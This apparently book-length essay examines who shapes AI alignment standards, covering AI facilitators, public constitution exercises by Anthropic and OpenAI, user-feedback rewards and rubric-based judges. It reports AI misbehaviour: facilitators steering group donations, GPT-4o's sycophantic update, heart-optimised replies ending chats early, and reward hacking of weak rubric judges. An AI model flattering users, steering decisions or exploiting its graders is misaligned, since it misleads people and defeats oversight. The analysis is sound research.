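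A statement that everyone can endorse may also hide the disagreement an AI company needs to know about. Some people want a sympathetic reply for the panicking user and others want a practical one, but they could all accept "The chatbot should be supportive and useful." That statement would be little help to a rater choosing between a warm reply and a blunt one.

Another objection concerns the procedure itself. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM in response to the experiments, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational parts of deliberation. The Habermas Machine leaves most of these out. Participants write to the machine in private and never question one another. This prevents a loud member from dominating, but it also means that nobody has to answer anyone else's reasons.

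### AI facilitators in live discussions

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested AI facilitators in live conversations. The 879 people who completed the two studies worked in groups of three and helped decide how to divide $7,200 among nine real charities. In each of three rounds, participants privately divided a budget among three charities, chatted by text for five minutes, and privately divided it again. Groups whose members agreed more had more influence on the final donation.

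One study, with 204 people, compared three small models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. The other, with 675 people, used only Gemini and compared three conditions. In one, the facilitator mainly summarised. In another, it worked from a list of ways discussions go wrong, such as agreeing too early without giving reasons. The third had no facilitator.

Neither kind of facilitator significantly increased agreement, but there was little room to improve: the median group in the first round scored about 91 out of 100 for agreement after talking. The facilitators did change how groups divided the money among charities. The average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower with the facilitator that followed the list, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one, than in groups without a facilitator. Both facilitators also raised or lowered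 the shares for other charities.

Nobody had told the AI to oppose the women's charity. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the facilitators kept restating the splits participants had proposed. When a facilitator repeated an unusual proposal in tidy form, the other participants could end up negotiating around that number. The reward for agreement may have made this worse, because any clear number gives people a quick way to agree.

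The researchers had not planned to look for steering, and a search across nine charities and two facilitators will produce some differences by chance. The drop for the women's charity is unlikely to be due to chance, since its p-value was below 0.001 in both conditions. The explanation based on transcripts is less certain, because the experiment had no facilitator that was forbidden to repeat numbers.

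Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the transcripts show no consistent change in how evenly people took turns. On a five-point scale, people rated how heard they felt at 4.5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind. Parisi and colleagues call the mismatch an "illusion of inclusion". They also write that participants trusted the process more when the AI steered it, but none of the survey questions they list is about trust in the process, so the claim seems to rest on people's preferences and comments.

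The experiment had no human facilitators, so it can't show whether they would have steered the groups more or less. The sessions also lasted only five minutes, and the participants had little to disagree about. A facilitator might do more good, or more harm, in a longer session on a divisive question.

### Does AI remove dominance or standardise it?

An AI facilitator can stop one participant from doing all the talking, but it may do much of the talking itself. In the charity experiment, the summarising facilitator wrote an average of 186 words per discussion, while the three people together wrote 128. GPT-5 mini wrote 85% of the words in its groups. Claude Haiku wrote the least of the three models in the first study, and participants liked it least.

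In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) support AI facilitation because it could make discussion affordable for thousands of people. But they warn, citing earlier studies, that minority views are often underrepresented both in the text that language models learn from and in the summaries they write. The Habermas Machine did give minority critiques extra weight, but its designers had built it to win approval from each member of a small group, and an ordinary chatbot asked to condense 5,000 comments has no such step.

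Whether a summary underrepresents a view depends on what the summary is for. If 5% of participants want the chatbot to mention prayer, a strictly proportional 100-word summary would give them five words. That might be enough for reporting public opinion if the summary also states the percentage. It would be a poor way to find out what the designers have overlooked, because only one participant may have noticed a given problem.

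The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, shows participants only the drafts it predicts they will rank highly. According to *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, these predictions may be less accurate for people who struggle to put their views into words or who write most naturally in another language or in non-standard English. They can't correct the mistake by voting if the statement they would have chosen is never shown.

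Human facilitators have these faults too, but different people are likely to have different ones. Suppose each facilitator shifts support for a reply by 5 percentage points, up or down at random. Across 25 facilitators, the average shift would typically be about 1 point. If one AI system runs every group and always shifts support up by 5 points, the error stays at 5 points however many groups take part. Under the assumptions used earlier, full optimisation would then raise the reply's share of the model's answers from 50% to 88% on an evenly split question.

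The evidence so far suggests that AI facilitators replace many uneven influences with a more uniform one. This has some advantages, because an organiser can publish the AI's instructions, replay the same opening statements with a different model, and measure how the summary changes, none of which is practical with a person. But changing the instructions alone may not remove the influence. In the charity experiment, two facilitators with different instructions both reduced the share for the same charity, and both ran on Gemini.

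In the Habermas Machine's trial with a representative sample of UK residents, separate groups tended to move in the same direction on controversial issues. Tessler and colleagues concluded that the groups had found good reasons to move and that biases in the AI did not cause the shift. A biased facilitator would also move separate groups in the same direction, so an organiser who relied on one AI facilitator would need to rule out bias each time.

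### Limiting the facilitator's influence

The simplest protection is to ask everyone for a private judgement before the discussion and again afterwards, and to keep both. The first answer shows what people thought before anyone could influence them. It also stops a facilitator from presenting a view that emerged late in the session as what the group wanted all along. In the chatbot workshop, each person would privately choose between the warm and the practical reply, discuss them with the group, and then privately choose again.

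Discussion can move people by itself, so the change between the two answers does not measure the facilitator's power. In *Deliberation and Polarization*, a laboratory experiment with 216 people, deliberation consistently moved decisions about sharing money with a refugee organisation towards benchmarks of fairness, even in like-minded groups. To isolate the facilitator's effect, the organiser has to assign facilitators to groups at random and compare the changes. If support for the warm reply rises by about 4 points under nine facilitators and by 20 under the tenth, the organiser has reason to look more closely at the tenth.

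Each facilitator needs to lead several groups for this comparison. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether an unusual result came from the facilitator or the group. Using many facilitators also limits how much any one of them can affect the overall result, as the design-effect table shows. If a group meets more than once, the organiser can give it a different facilitator each time, so that no one person shapes its views on every question. With AI facilitators, rotation would mean varying both the models and the instructions, and leaving some groups without a facilitator as a baseline. Rotation cannot cancel a bias that all the facilitators share, and they may well share one if the same organiser hires and trains them all.

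Scripts reduce the differences between facilitators. Spada and Vreeland used 12 moderators and found no effects specific to any of them, probably because each read from a script. But the moderators with one-sided scripts still moved their groups. A script therefore transfers power from the facilitator to whoever wrote it, and outsiders can check it only if the organiser publishes it. The script should cover the end of the session as well as the beginning. For example, it could require the facilitator to ask for remaining objections and hold a secret vote before declaring agreement. A rule that everyone speaks once before anyone speaks twice is also easy to write down, and an observer can tell whether the facilitator followed it.

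Participants should also approve the summary before it is used as data. The Habermas Machine shows one way to do this, with private critiques, a revision and a vote. A show of hands in front of the facilitator would be a much weaker check, since anyone who objects has to delay the group. The organiser should report how many people approved and attach the objections of those who did not.

Participants can approve a poor summary even in a private vote, because they may like a well-written text without noticing what it omits. Asking each participant which of their own points is missing would help, as would having someone other than the facilitator compare the summary with the statements people wrote beforehand. In the chatbot workshop, that comparison would show that three people had asked for practical help.

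## Can the public set the standards that raters apply?

In most of the sessions described so far, participants gave opinions that an organiser might later turn into rules. A few projects have let outsiders write the rules or vote on them. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to try out democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave. Anthropic and OpenAI have also run their own exercises, each with about 1,000 people.

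When the public votes on rules, the organiser still chooses the participants, supplies the first statements, removes unsuitable ones and sets how much support a rule needs. The organiser also turns the winning statements into instructions that raters can apply, and the company decides whether to follow them.

### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-documented attempt to let the public set these standards, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. They used Anthropic's Constitutional AI, so the rater was an AI model that judged harmlessness by the public's rules, written as a list of principles called a constitution.

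A survey firm recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools could not balance the sample by race. The researchers admitted only people who said they had recently read news about generative AI and had discussed it with friends or family, because an earlier trial without this filter had drawn many nonsense answers. They thought the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT takes much less interest in AI than reading about AI and discussing it, so the sample probably contained too many people interested in technology.

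Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. A participant normally had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. Participants never talked to one another, so no facilitator could steer them. Participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

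The researchers removed about three-quarters of the statements, which left 275. They cut duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything irrelevant, and rewrote unclear statements where they could. They also cut requests that a constitution could not fulfill, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", since the model had no means of reporting anything.

To choose among the 275, they used a score that rewards agreement between groups with different opinions. Polis sorted the participants by their votes into a group of 708 and a group of 386. (These add up to more than 1,002, and the paper does not explain the difference.) The score is:

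group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

A statement with 95% support in the larger group and 60% in the smaller would have about 83% support overall but score only 0.57. The length of Anthropic's constitution determined the score a public statement needed to be included. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in the constitution and took the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95 ideas. They wanted a fair comparison and feared that training might fail on a document of a very different length. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, which a statement could reach with about 85% support in each group.

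Under this score, 28% of the smaller group could block a statement by disagreeing or passing, even if everyone in the larger group agreed. A minority spread across both groups has no such protection, since a statement that 10% of each group opposes can still score 0.81. Chance also affected the scores. Each statement received about 140 votes on average, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group, so the estimate of that group's support had a margin of error of around 10 percentage points.

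Three researchers then merged similar statements. For example, separate statements that AI should never control humans, should not rule them, and should have no ambition to lead them became one rule. Each idea then counted once, no matter how many participants had suggested it. Anthropic's constitution, by contrast, gives some ideas extra weight by repeating them, such as by using the word "harmless" six times.

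Finally, the researchers reworded the statements as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." The public constitution had 75 principles. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to write constitutions, left these principles out because researchers had modified them, and used some of the participants' original statements instead.

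Results from Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that rewording matters. They had a small language model choose between replies using 185 different principles, and compared its choices with people's. Principles that described good behaviour had 27% higher odds of matching people's choices than principles that described bad behaviour. If a negative principle matched 55% of the time, a positive one would match about 61%. But when the researchers trained models on Anthropic's constitution, the models followed specific prohibitions better than positive, abstract aims. More than half of the public's principles are positive, so they may accurately describe what people like but still be hard to train into a model. Both findings come from models with 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle abstract aims better.

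### What the public constitution changed

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, presenting all sides, and being accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic's had rules that the public version lacked, such as avoiding the appearance of medical expertise and preferring replies suitable for children.

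The process favoured uncontroversial rules. The researchers had labelled eight of the 21 starting statements as potentially controversial, including statements about free speech, historical injustice, marginalised communities and support for democracy. None of the eight reached the final constitution, although a rule against expanding on conspiracy theories resembles one of them. Nine of the other 13 were included, some of them merged with participants' statements. Anthropic's constitution has four principles about not offending people from non-Western or poorer countries, while the public's has none. The people those principles protect were mostly not in the sample.

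To see whether the rules affected behaviour, Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public and standard models scored almost the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). On a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories. The improvement was larger for disability, which fits the public's rule on the subject.

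Neither model leaned further left or right than the other. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every political group, apparently because it declined to give an opinion more often.

Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness between the models. They rated the models differently on harm, but the paper is inconsistent about which one did better, because its table labels the score "harmfulness" and its text labels it "harmlessness". The gap was small: 22 points on this scale means that raters preferred one model about 53% of the time.

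The researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. When they asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, and the standard model replied that it had no view. These examples show that the models could differ, but not how often they did in ordinary use. The rest of the training was identical, so the experiment is good evidence that public rules can change a model, though it does not measure how closely the model followed them.

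Anthropic had not committed to using the result in its products. The instructions told participants that their rules would "directly instruct our AI chatbot's behavior", which was true of the experimental model. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights that came from this research.

### OpenAI's collective alignment exercise

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It contains top-level rules, along with defaults that users or developers can override. In February 2025, OpenAI reported pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. That August, its *Collective alignment* (2025) described a fuller exercise and the resulting changes.

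OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their native language. OpenAI did not ask them to read the Model Spec. Each person saw between 5 and 20 prompts, which OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. For every prompt, participants ranked four replies, gave their reasons, scored some ready-made criteria and wrote their own.

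To find where people disagreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same replies according to that document. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement with GPT-5's reading of the Model Spec, which leaves much open to interpretation. OpenAI acknowledges that another model might have ranked the replies differently, and that GPT-5 had already been trained on human preference data. That training could have led it to agree with people more often than the Model Spec alone would justify.

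OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals in two ways. In one, a reasoning model drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher caught subtleties that the automated method missed. In one case, for example, participants would have valued a reply that recognised indirect signs of suicidal intent. The exercise focused on preferences that the crowd shared. OpenAI then decided in an internal review which changes to adopt, and changes to the highest-level rules were the least likely to be accepted. The company did not check its understanding of participants' views by showing them the final proposals.

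LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that OpenAI adopted a change on political content for a broad audience, refused one on political content tailored to particular audiences, and deferred one on erotica for adults.

According to OpenAI, participants judged single replies and had no reason to consider what would happen at scale. One persuasive message to one voter may look harmless, but a tool that writes a different message for every voter could make mass manipulation easy. Participants also judged erotica without weighing it against children's safety. These are fair reasons not to treat the rankings as votes, but OpenAI designed the exercise with this limit. It could have explained the wider risks to participants and asked them again.

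In January 2026, the company released more of what the same people had written. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, present about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, some of them ready-made and others written by participants. On a scale from −10 to 10, people had rated how strongly a reply should meet or avoid each one. When the researchers use the full set to score a reply, each criterion the reply meets contributes:

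average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

Participants didn't see the criteria that others had written, so only the author of each one rated it. A ready-made criterion that 16 people had rated therefore counted twice as much as a participant's criterion with the same rating. Giving more weight to criteria that more people have rated makes statistical sense, but it also favours the ones the organisers thought to include.

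A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some criteria in the full version call for Islamic context, while others call for leaving religion out unless the user raises it. The short version omits both and keeps criteria for a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

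They tested both versions with 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. Each version was right a little over 60% of the time when predicting which of two replies a person would prefer, and the two ranked replies the same way in about 90% of cases. The test could show little about what minorities had lost, though, because every reply was either the crowd's earlier favourite or a rewrite of it.

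The criteria represent participants' views, and OpenAI has not adopted them as rules. In March 2026, OpenAI said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in collective alignment as a way for the public to give feedback.

### Public goals and expert rules

A public rule can be so vague that whoever applies it has to make the real decision. Collective Constitutional AI, for example, produced the instruction "Choose the response that has the most good qualities." Buyl and colleagues compared raters to judges, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) makes the same comparison for AI models that apply general rules. *Chain of Alignment* (Konya, Ovadya and colleagues, 2024) argues that such vague wording shifts the power to set standards from the public towards the model.

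They also see a problem with asking the public for precise rules. Someone who wants a chatbot to keep a person in crisis alive may support a rule that would do the opposite, because they have wrongly predicted its effects. Konya and colleagues therefore asked the public for goals and left the rules to experts. They tried this on three kinds of mental health question, from general information to emergencies:

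1. About 300 members of the US public discussed what they wanted, and GPT-4 drafted goals from statements that different groups supported.
2. Seven mental health experts spent two hours improving the drafts.
3. Another panel of about 300 people voted. A goal needed more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in the least supportive group, with groups based on characteristics such as age, religion and political party.
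4. The experts, with help from GPT-4, wrote 9 to 27 rules for each kind of question and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each goal.

Overall support for the final sets of goals was between 96% and 98%. An earlier process that asked the public about a complete mental health policy reached 76% support. Konya and colleagues suspect that people agree more readily on goals than on policies, but the experts' editing or other differences between the projects could also have raised support.

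The rules become a score for any reply. Each rule's weight is the share of experts who expect it to help a goal minus the share who expect it to hurt, averaged over all the goals. GPT-4o judges how well the reply follows each rule, from −1 to 1, and the score is the weighted average:

score = sum of (weight × how well the reply follows the rule) / sum of weights

Suppose the user panicking about a presentation gets a reply that fully follows a rule with weight 0.6 and breaks one with weight 0.2. The score is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5. On 65 test replies, scores calculated this way correlated at 0.84 with experts' judgements of how well the replies served the goals.

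This is good evidence that a model can apply the experts' rules much as experts would. It is weaker evidence that the public would approve of the replies, because the public saw neither the replies nor the rules. Experts may also have to settle conflicts between values when they write the rules. Nearly everyone might support both keeping users safe and respecting their choices, yet disagree about whether a chatbot should keep urging a reluctant person to call for help.

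STELA, a 2024 project by researchers at Google DeepMind, held facilitated discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States, whose views a national vote could easily overlook. Participants discussed text written by language models, and the researchers drew rules from what they said. A participant could point out a harm that most people had never noticed, and didn't need 85% support from everyone else to do so. The researchers still chose the groups and interpreted the conversations, and small discussion groups cannot show how common a view is. The project tested a method and did not bind Google to the results.

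### What people ask for in their own words

Polis and the OpenAI exercise gave people material to react to. The survey behind the PRISM dataset instead asked 1,500 people around the world to write their own instructions for an AI model in two to five sentences. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the answers by the values they expressed.

Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by friendly helpfulness at 23% and usefulness and politeness at 22% each. People who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted facts from reliable institutions or expert consensus, while others wanted all sides so they could decide for themselves. A few wanted unpopular views that they thought political correctness suppressed. All of them would support "as truthful as possible" in a public vote, but a rater given that standard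 still wouldn't know what to do when the experts agree and a user asks for the other side.

Respondents disagreed on some subjects. Of those who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to, 33% did not, and the rest had mixed feelings. One person wanted "a false compassion", while others found human-like behaviour creepy. Of those who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% objected, often calling them censorship. Of all respondents, 18% said that AI should not try to influence people or should avoid bias, but they disagreed about whether the existing bias was Western, left-wing or right-wing.

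Many answers contained conditions. For example, people wrote that a model should not sound human or use abusive language unless the user asked for it. Written rules can record such conditions, which are lost when raters only choose between two replies.

The answers averaged 40 words and people wrote them early in their thinking, so leaving a value out does not mean they rejected it. The sorting was also uncertain, as two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.49). Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture these differences. Their survey supports this for questions such as human likeness, though they trained no models to test it.

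### Who keeps control of the result?

Critics say these exercises let people participate without giving them power. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein used the word "tokenism" for consultations in which officials listen but promise nothing. The table shows who made the main decisions in three of the projects.

| Decision | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's 2025 exercise | Chain of Alignment |
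|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Researchers, through a survey firm | OpenAI | Researchers |
| Starting material | Researchers, then participants | OpenAI | Public discussion, summarised by GPT-4 |
| Removing or changing proposals | Researchers | OpenAI's researchers and models | Experts |
| Level of support needed | Researchers, to match Anthropic's document | No fixed level; internal review decided | Researchers |
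| Final wording | Researchers | OpenAI | Experts, with a public vote on the goals |
| Was an AI company bound? | No | No | No |

Only Chain of Alignment put its final goals to a public vote. In Collective Constitutional AI, people voted on statements that the researchers later merged and reworded.

By Arnstein's standard, the exercises at both companies were consultations. They led OpenAI to change its document and Anthropic to adopt a principle on disability, but the public could not have overruled either company. OpenAI has a reasonable case for keeping the final say on the most dangerous questions, because a survey of 1,000 people is a poor basis for dropping a protection against mass manipulation. Its case is weaker on matters of taste or fairness, where participants have at least as much right to an opinion as the staff who review their proposals.

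Companies also worry about how little participants know. The public constitution includes a rule to prefer the reply that "most indicates learning from mistakes and improvement". Asked whether it could learn new things, the public model replied that it was continuously learning and got smarter with more data. The standard model correctly said that it did not learn from new experiences. The public's rule apparently encouraged a false statement, although the same constitution repeatedly requires truth. Huang and colleagues had no method for ranking conflicting principles.

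Better information would help with mistakes like this. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of model behaviour and letting them deliberate. OpenAI's participants did see examples, but they could react only to prompts and replies the company selected. Chain of Alignment avoids asking the public for technical predictions but gives experts more influence. Participants could also see how a model behaves under their draft rules and then revise those rules, as a laboratory does between rounds of ratings.

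Critics also worry about majority rule because minorities may need protection most. The disability principle shows that a majority will sometimes vote for such protection. The lack of principles on non-Western audiences shows that a majority may also leave out people who have no vote. A score such as group-aware consensus can stop the larger group from imposing a rule on the smaller one, but it cannot make either group adopt a rule that only a minority needs.

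The hardest criticism to answer is that organisers look for consensus because it suits them. Huang and colleagues kept statements that both groups supported, OpenAI focused on shared preferences, and Chain of Alignment discarded goals without broad support. A company benefits if it can say that members of the public largely agree with each other and with the company's document.

Some of the agreement in Collective Constitutional AI is real, since the median score across all 275 statements was 0.70 before the researchers selected any. Huang and colleagues also published the votes and their calculations, so critics can try other cut-offs. But people agree easily on statements such as "AI should be respectful", and the process dropped the pair of statements on whether the common good or individual liberty should come first. A model still has to act when those values conflict. If the constitution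 gives no answer, the AI model that applies it and the company that trained that model decide.

OpenAI's partial remedy is personalisation, which would let users choose a warm or a cold chatbot. This suits disputes about tone, and many of the conditional instructions in the PRISM survey are requests for something similar. But the company still chooses the default for anyone who doesn't change the settings. Personalisation also can't settle whether a chatbot should write political messages aimed at particular voters, because the voters who receive the messages don't choose the settings.

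## Who holds control when users or AI models do the rating?

When users rate replies, the company still decides which clicks count and how much. It has less control over the ratings themselves, because someone who presses the thumbs-down button in ChatGPT has never seen the rating guide and, unlike a hired rater, can't lose a job for ignoring it. A company can give an AI judge any instructions it likes and run it on millions of replies, but AI judges also have biases that nobody wrote into their instructions.

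### What users can tell a company

ChatGPT shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under its replies. Users can also ask for a new reply and say whether it was better, worse or the same. Sometimes ChatGPT shows two replies and asks the user to pick one, which produces the same kind of record as a paid rater's comparison. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are harder to use because each concerns a single reply, and the company has to decide how to interpret a reply with no rating.

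Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 for *Constraining Participation*. They found that 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, 63% had rated a regenerated reply and 29% had written a comment. These figures can't be used to estimate how common feedback is among all users, because the researchers partly recruited people who had given some.

Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that the design of ChatGPT's feedback features encourages quick individual reactions and discourages discussion among users. People must use ChatGPT before they can rate it, so those it affects who don't use it cannot give ratings. Each user responds alone and cannot change a rating after learning that the reply was wrong. The comment box came with tick boxes for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, so OpenAI also chose the categories for complaints.

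The 152 people who had written comments mostly wanted to improve the system's performance. Social or ethical concerns were the least common listed motive. Only 11% of the commenters had heard back from OpenAI. The survey cannot show that the interface caused this focus on performance, because there was no other design to compare it with. Respondents were mostly young early adopters, and 41% had already used AI or data science tools in some depth, so they may have cared most about performance anyway.

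Users who click thumbs up or thumbs down are also judging answers to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that people who do this reward replies that repeat their own mistakes.

### Meta's heart reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, by Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025), describes how a company turns such clicks into a reward. The team used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly linked to whether new users were still active in their second week.

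The researchers labelled a million replies, with 1 for a heart and 0 for no heart, and trained a reward model to predict hearts. If a satisfied user pressed nothing, the reply still got a 0, which counted against it. Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so the researchers raised the share of replies with hearts to one in ten for training.

Han and colleagues combined this reward with helpfulness and safety rewards that they had trained on annotators' judgements. They kept the weights on those two at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied only the weight on hearts. Each version of the chatbot then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

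| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise means about 128 hearts per 100,000 replies instead of 100. As hearts increased, the model became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It sometimes said goodbye to people who had not finished, because users often give a heart at the end of a conversation. The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, and the researchers relied on the safety reward to counteract this. Users supplied the hearts, but Meta decided to treat them as a sign of satisfaction and chose how much helpfulness to give up for more of them.

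### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025 with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

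Before the release, the automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had to choose between the favourable results and a few people's impressions. It relied on the results and completed the release on 25 April. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

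OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It gave no comparison of the model with and without the new reward, so it is uncertain how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs ratings. ChatGPT's memory of past conversations also made the problem worse in some cases. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, an InstructGPT researcher who had since left OpenAI, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

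A few days earlier, OpenAI said in a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a way to teach models how to apply the principles in its Model Spec. The Model Spec explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the ratings probably helped teach the model to interpret those principles in a way that contradicted them.

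No user had asked for a model that flattered everyone, but sincere reactions from millions of people can add up to a model that few of them would have chosen. A user panicking about a presentation might give a thumbs-up to "You'll be brilliant!" and regret it after the presentation, when it is too late to change the rating. Still, OpenAI had decided how much the thumbs ratings counted and released the model despite its testers' doubts. It accepted that interpreting users' feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility".

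### How a model applies a written standard

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model in training first criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers in the light of written principles. A judge model then compared replies as a rater would:

1. The model in training writes two replies to a prompt.
2. The software draws a principle at random from the constitution and turns it into a question, such as which reply is less harmful.
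3. The judge model reads the prompt, the replies and the question, often after some worked examples, and gives each reply a probability of being the better one.
4. These probabilities become preference data for a reward model, and training continues as it would with human ratings.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces the use of rubrics as rewards back to Constitutional AI, which used the same general principles for every prompt. Newer methods often use a separate rubric for each prompt.

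In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI models medical and science questions with reference answers and had them write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers set the weights for these labels by hand, at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.

During training, a small language model wrote 16 answers to each question. GPT-4o-mini checked each answer against the criteria, and the answer's score was the share of the total weight it earned. The researchers trained the model on these scores with GRPO, one of the two methods Ali and colleagues compared.

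Suppose a company writes such a rubric for the user who is panicking about a presentation. Answer A is two warm sentences of sympathy. Answer B is a long practice plan that doesn't mention the panic.

| Criterion | Label | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a practice plan | Essential | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Avoids promising success | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Acknowledges the worry | Optional | 0.3 | Yes | No |
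| Is short | Optional | 0.3 | Yes | No |

The weights add up to 2.5, and B wins:

score of A = (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 2.5 = 0.60

score of B = (1.0 + 0.9) / 2.5 = 0.76

Now the author decides that acknowledging the worry is essential, which raises its weight from 0.3 to 1.0. The weights add up to 3.2, and A wins:

score of A = (0.9 + 1.0 + 0.3) / 3.2 = 0.69

score of B = (1.0 + 0.9) / 3.2 = 0.59

With the label "important" and a weight of 0.7, the two answers would tie. The judge model's eight verdicts are the same in every case. Reversing the result takes a change to one word in a file, whereas with human raters enough people would have to choose differently.

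Leaving out the numerical weights leaves the judge to balance the criteria, and nobody can read off the balance it used. Gunjal and colleagues also tried this approach. They gave the judge the whole rubric and had it give a single mark from 1 to 10, which worked better overall than fixed weights. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, it raised scores by up to 31% compared with training on marks from a judge that had no rubric.

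The reference answers are another source of control. In a separate experiment on HealthBench, models trained with AI-written rubrics scored 35.9% if the rubric-writing model had seen a reference answer and 32.0% if it had not. Models trained with rubrics written by people scored 34.8%. On this evidence, AI models can write rubrics about as well as people can when given good reference answers, and whoever chooses those answers influences every rubric based on them.

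### Choosing the judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained copies of the same small model with two judges, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger but more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. They used three leading models from different companies to check the judges' verdicts. At regular intervals, they counted how many of the criteria that a judge had newly marked as met all three checkers rejected.

On medical questions, the share that the checkers rejected rose from 39% to 65% under the weaker judge but stayed between 15% and 21% under the stronger one. The most common error was passing an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. A company that saves money on its judge may therefore get a model that has learned to exploit that judge's mistakes.

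A good judge did not make up for a poor rubric. The three checkers preferred the answers of the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of medical questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and only about 9% rewarded it for being correct or avoiding a fault. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that listing what an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it can go wrong. AI models made all these comparisons, so the experiment does not show which answers doctors would prefer. The researchers had enough computing power for only one training run per setup.

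Other researchers are trying to stop models from exploiting rubrics. The method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the model cannot learn to satisfy one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to fix faulty rubrics before training starts. Neither method settles who should write the rubric.

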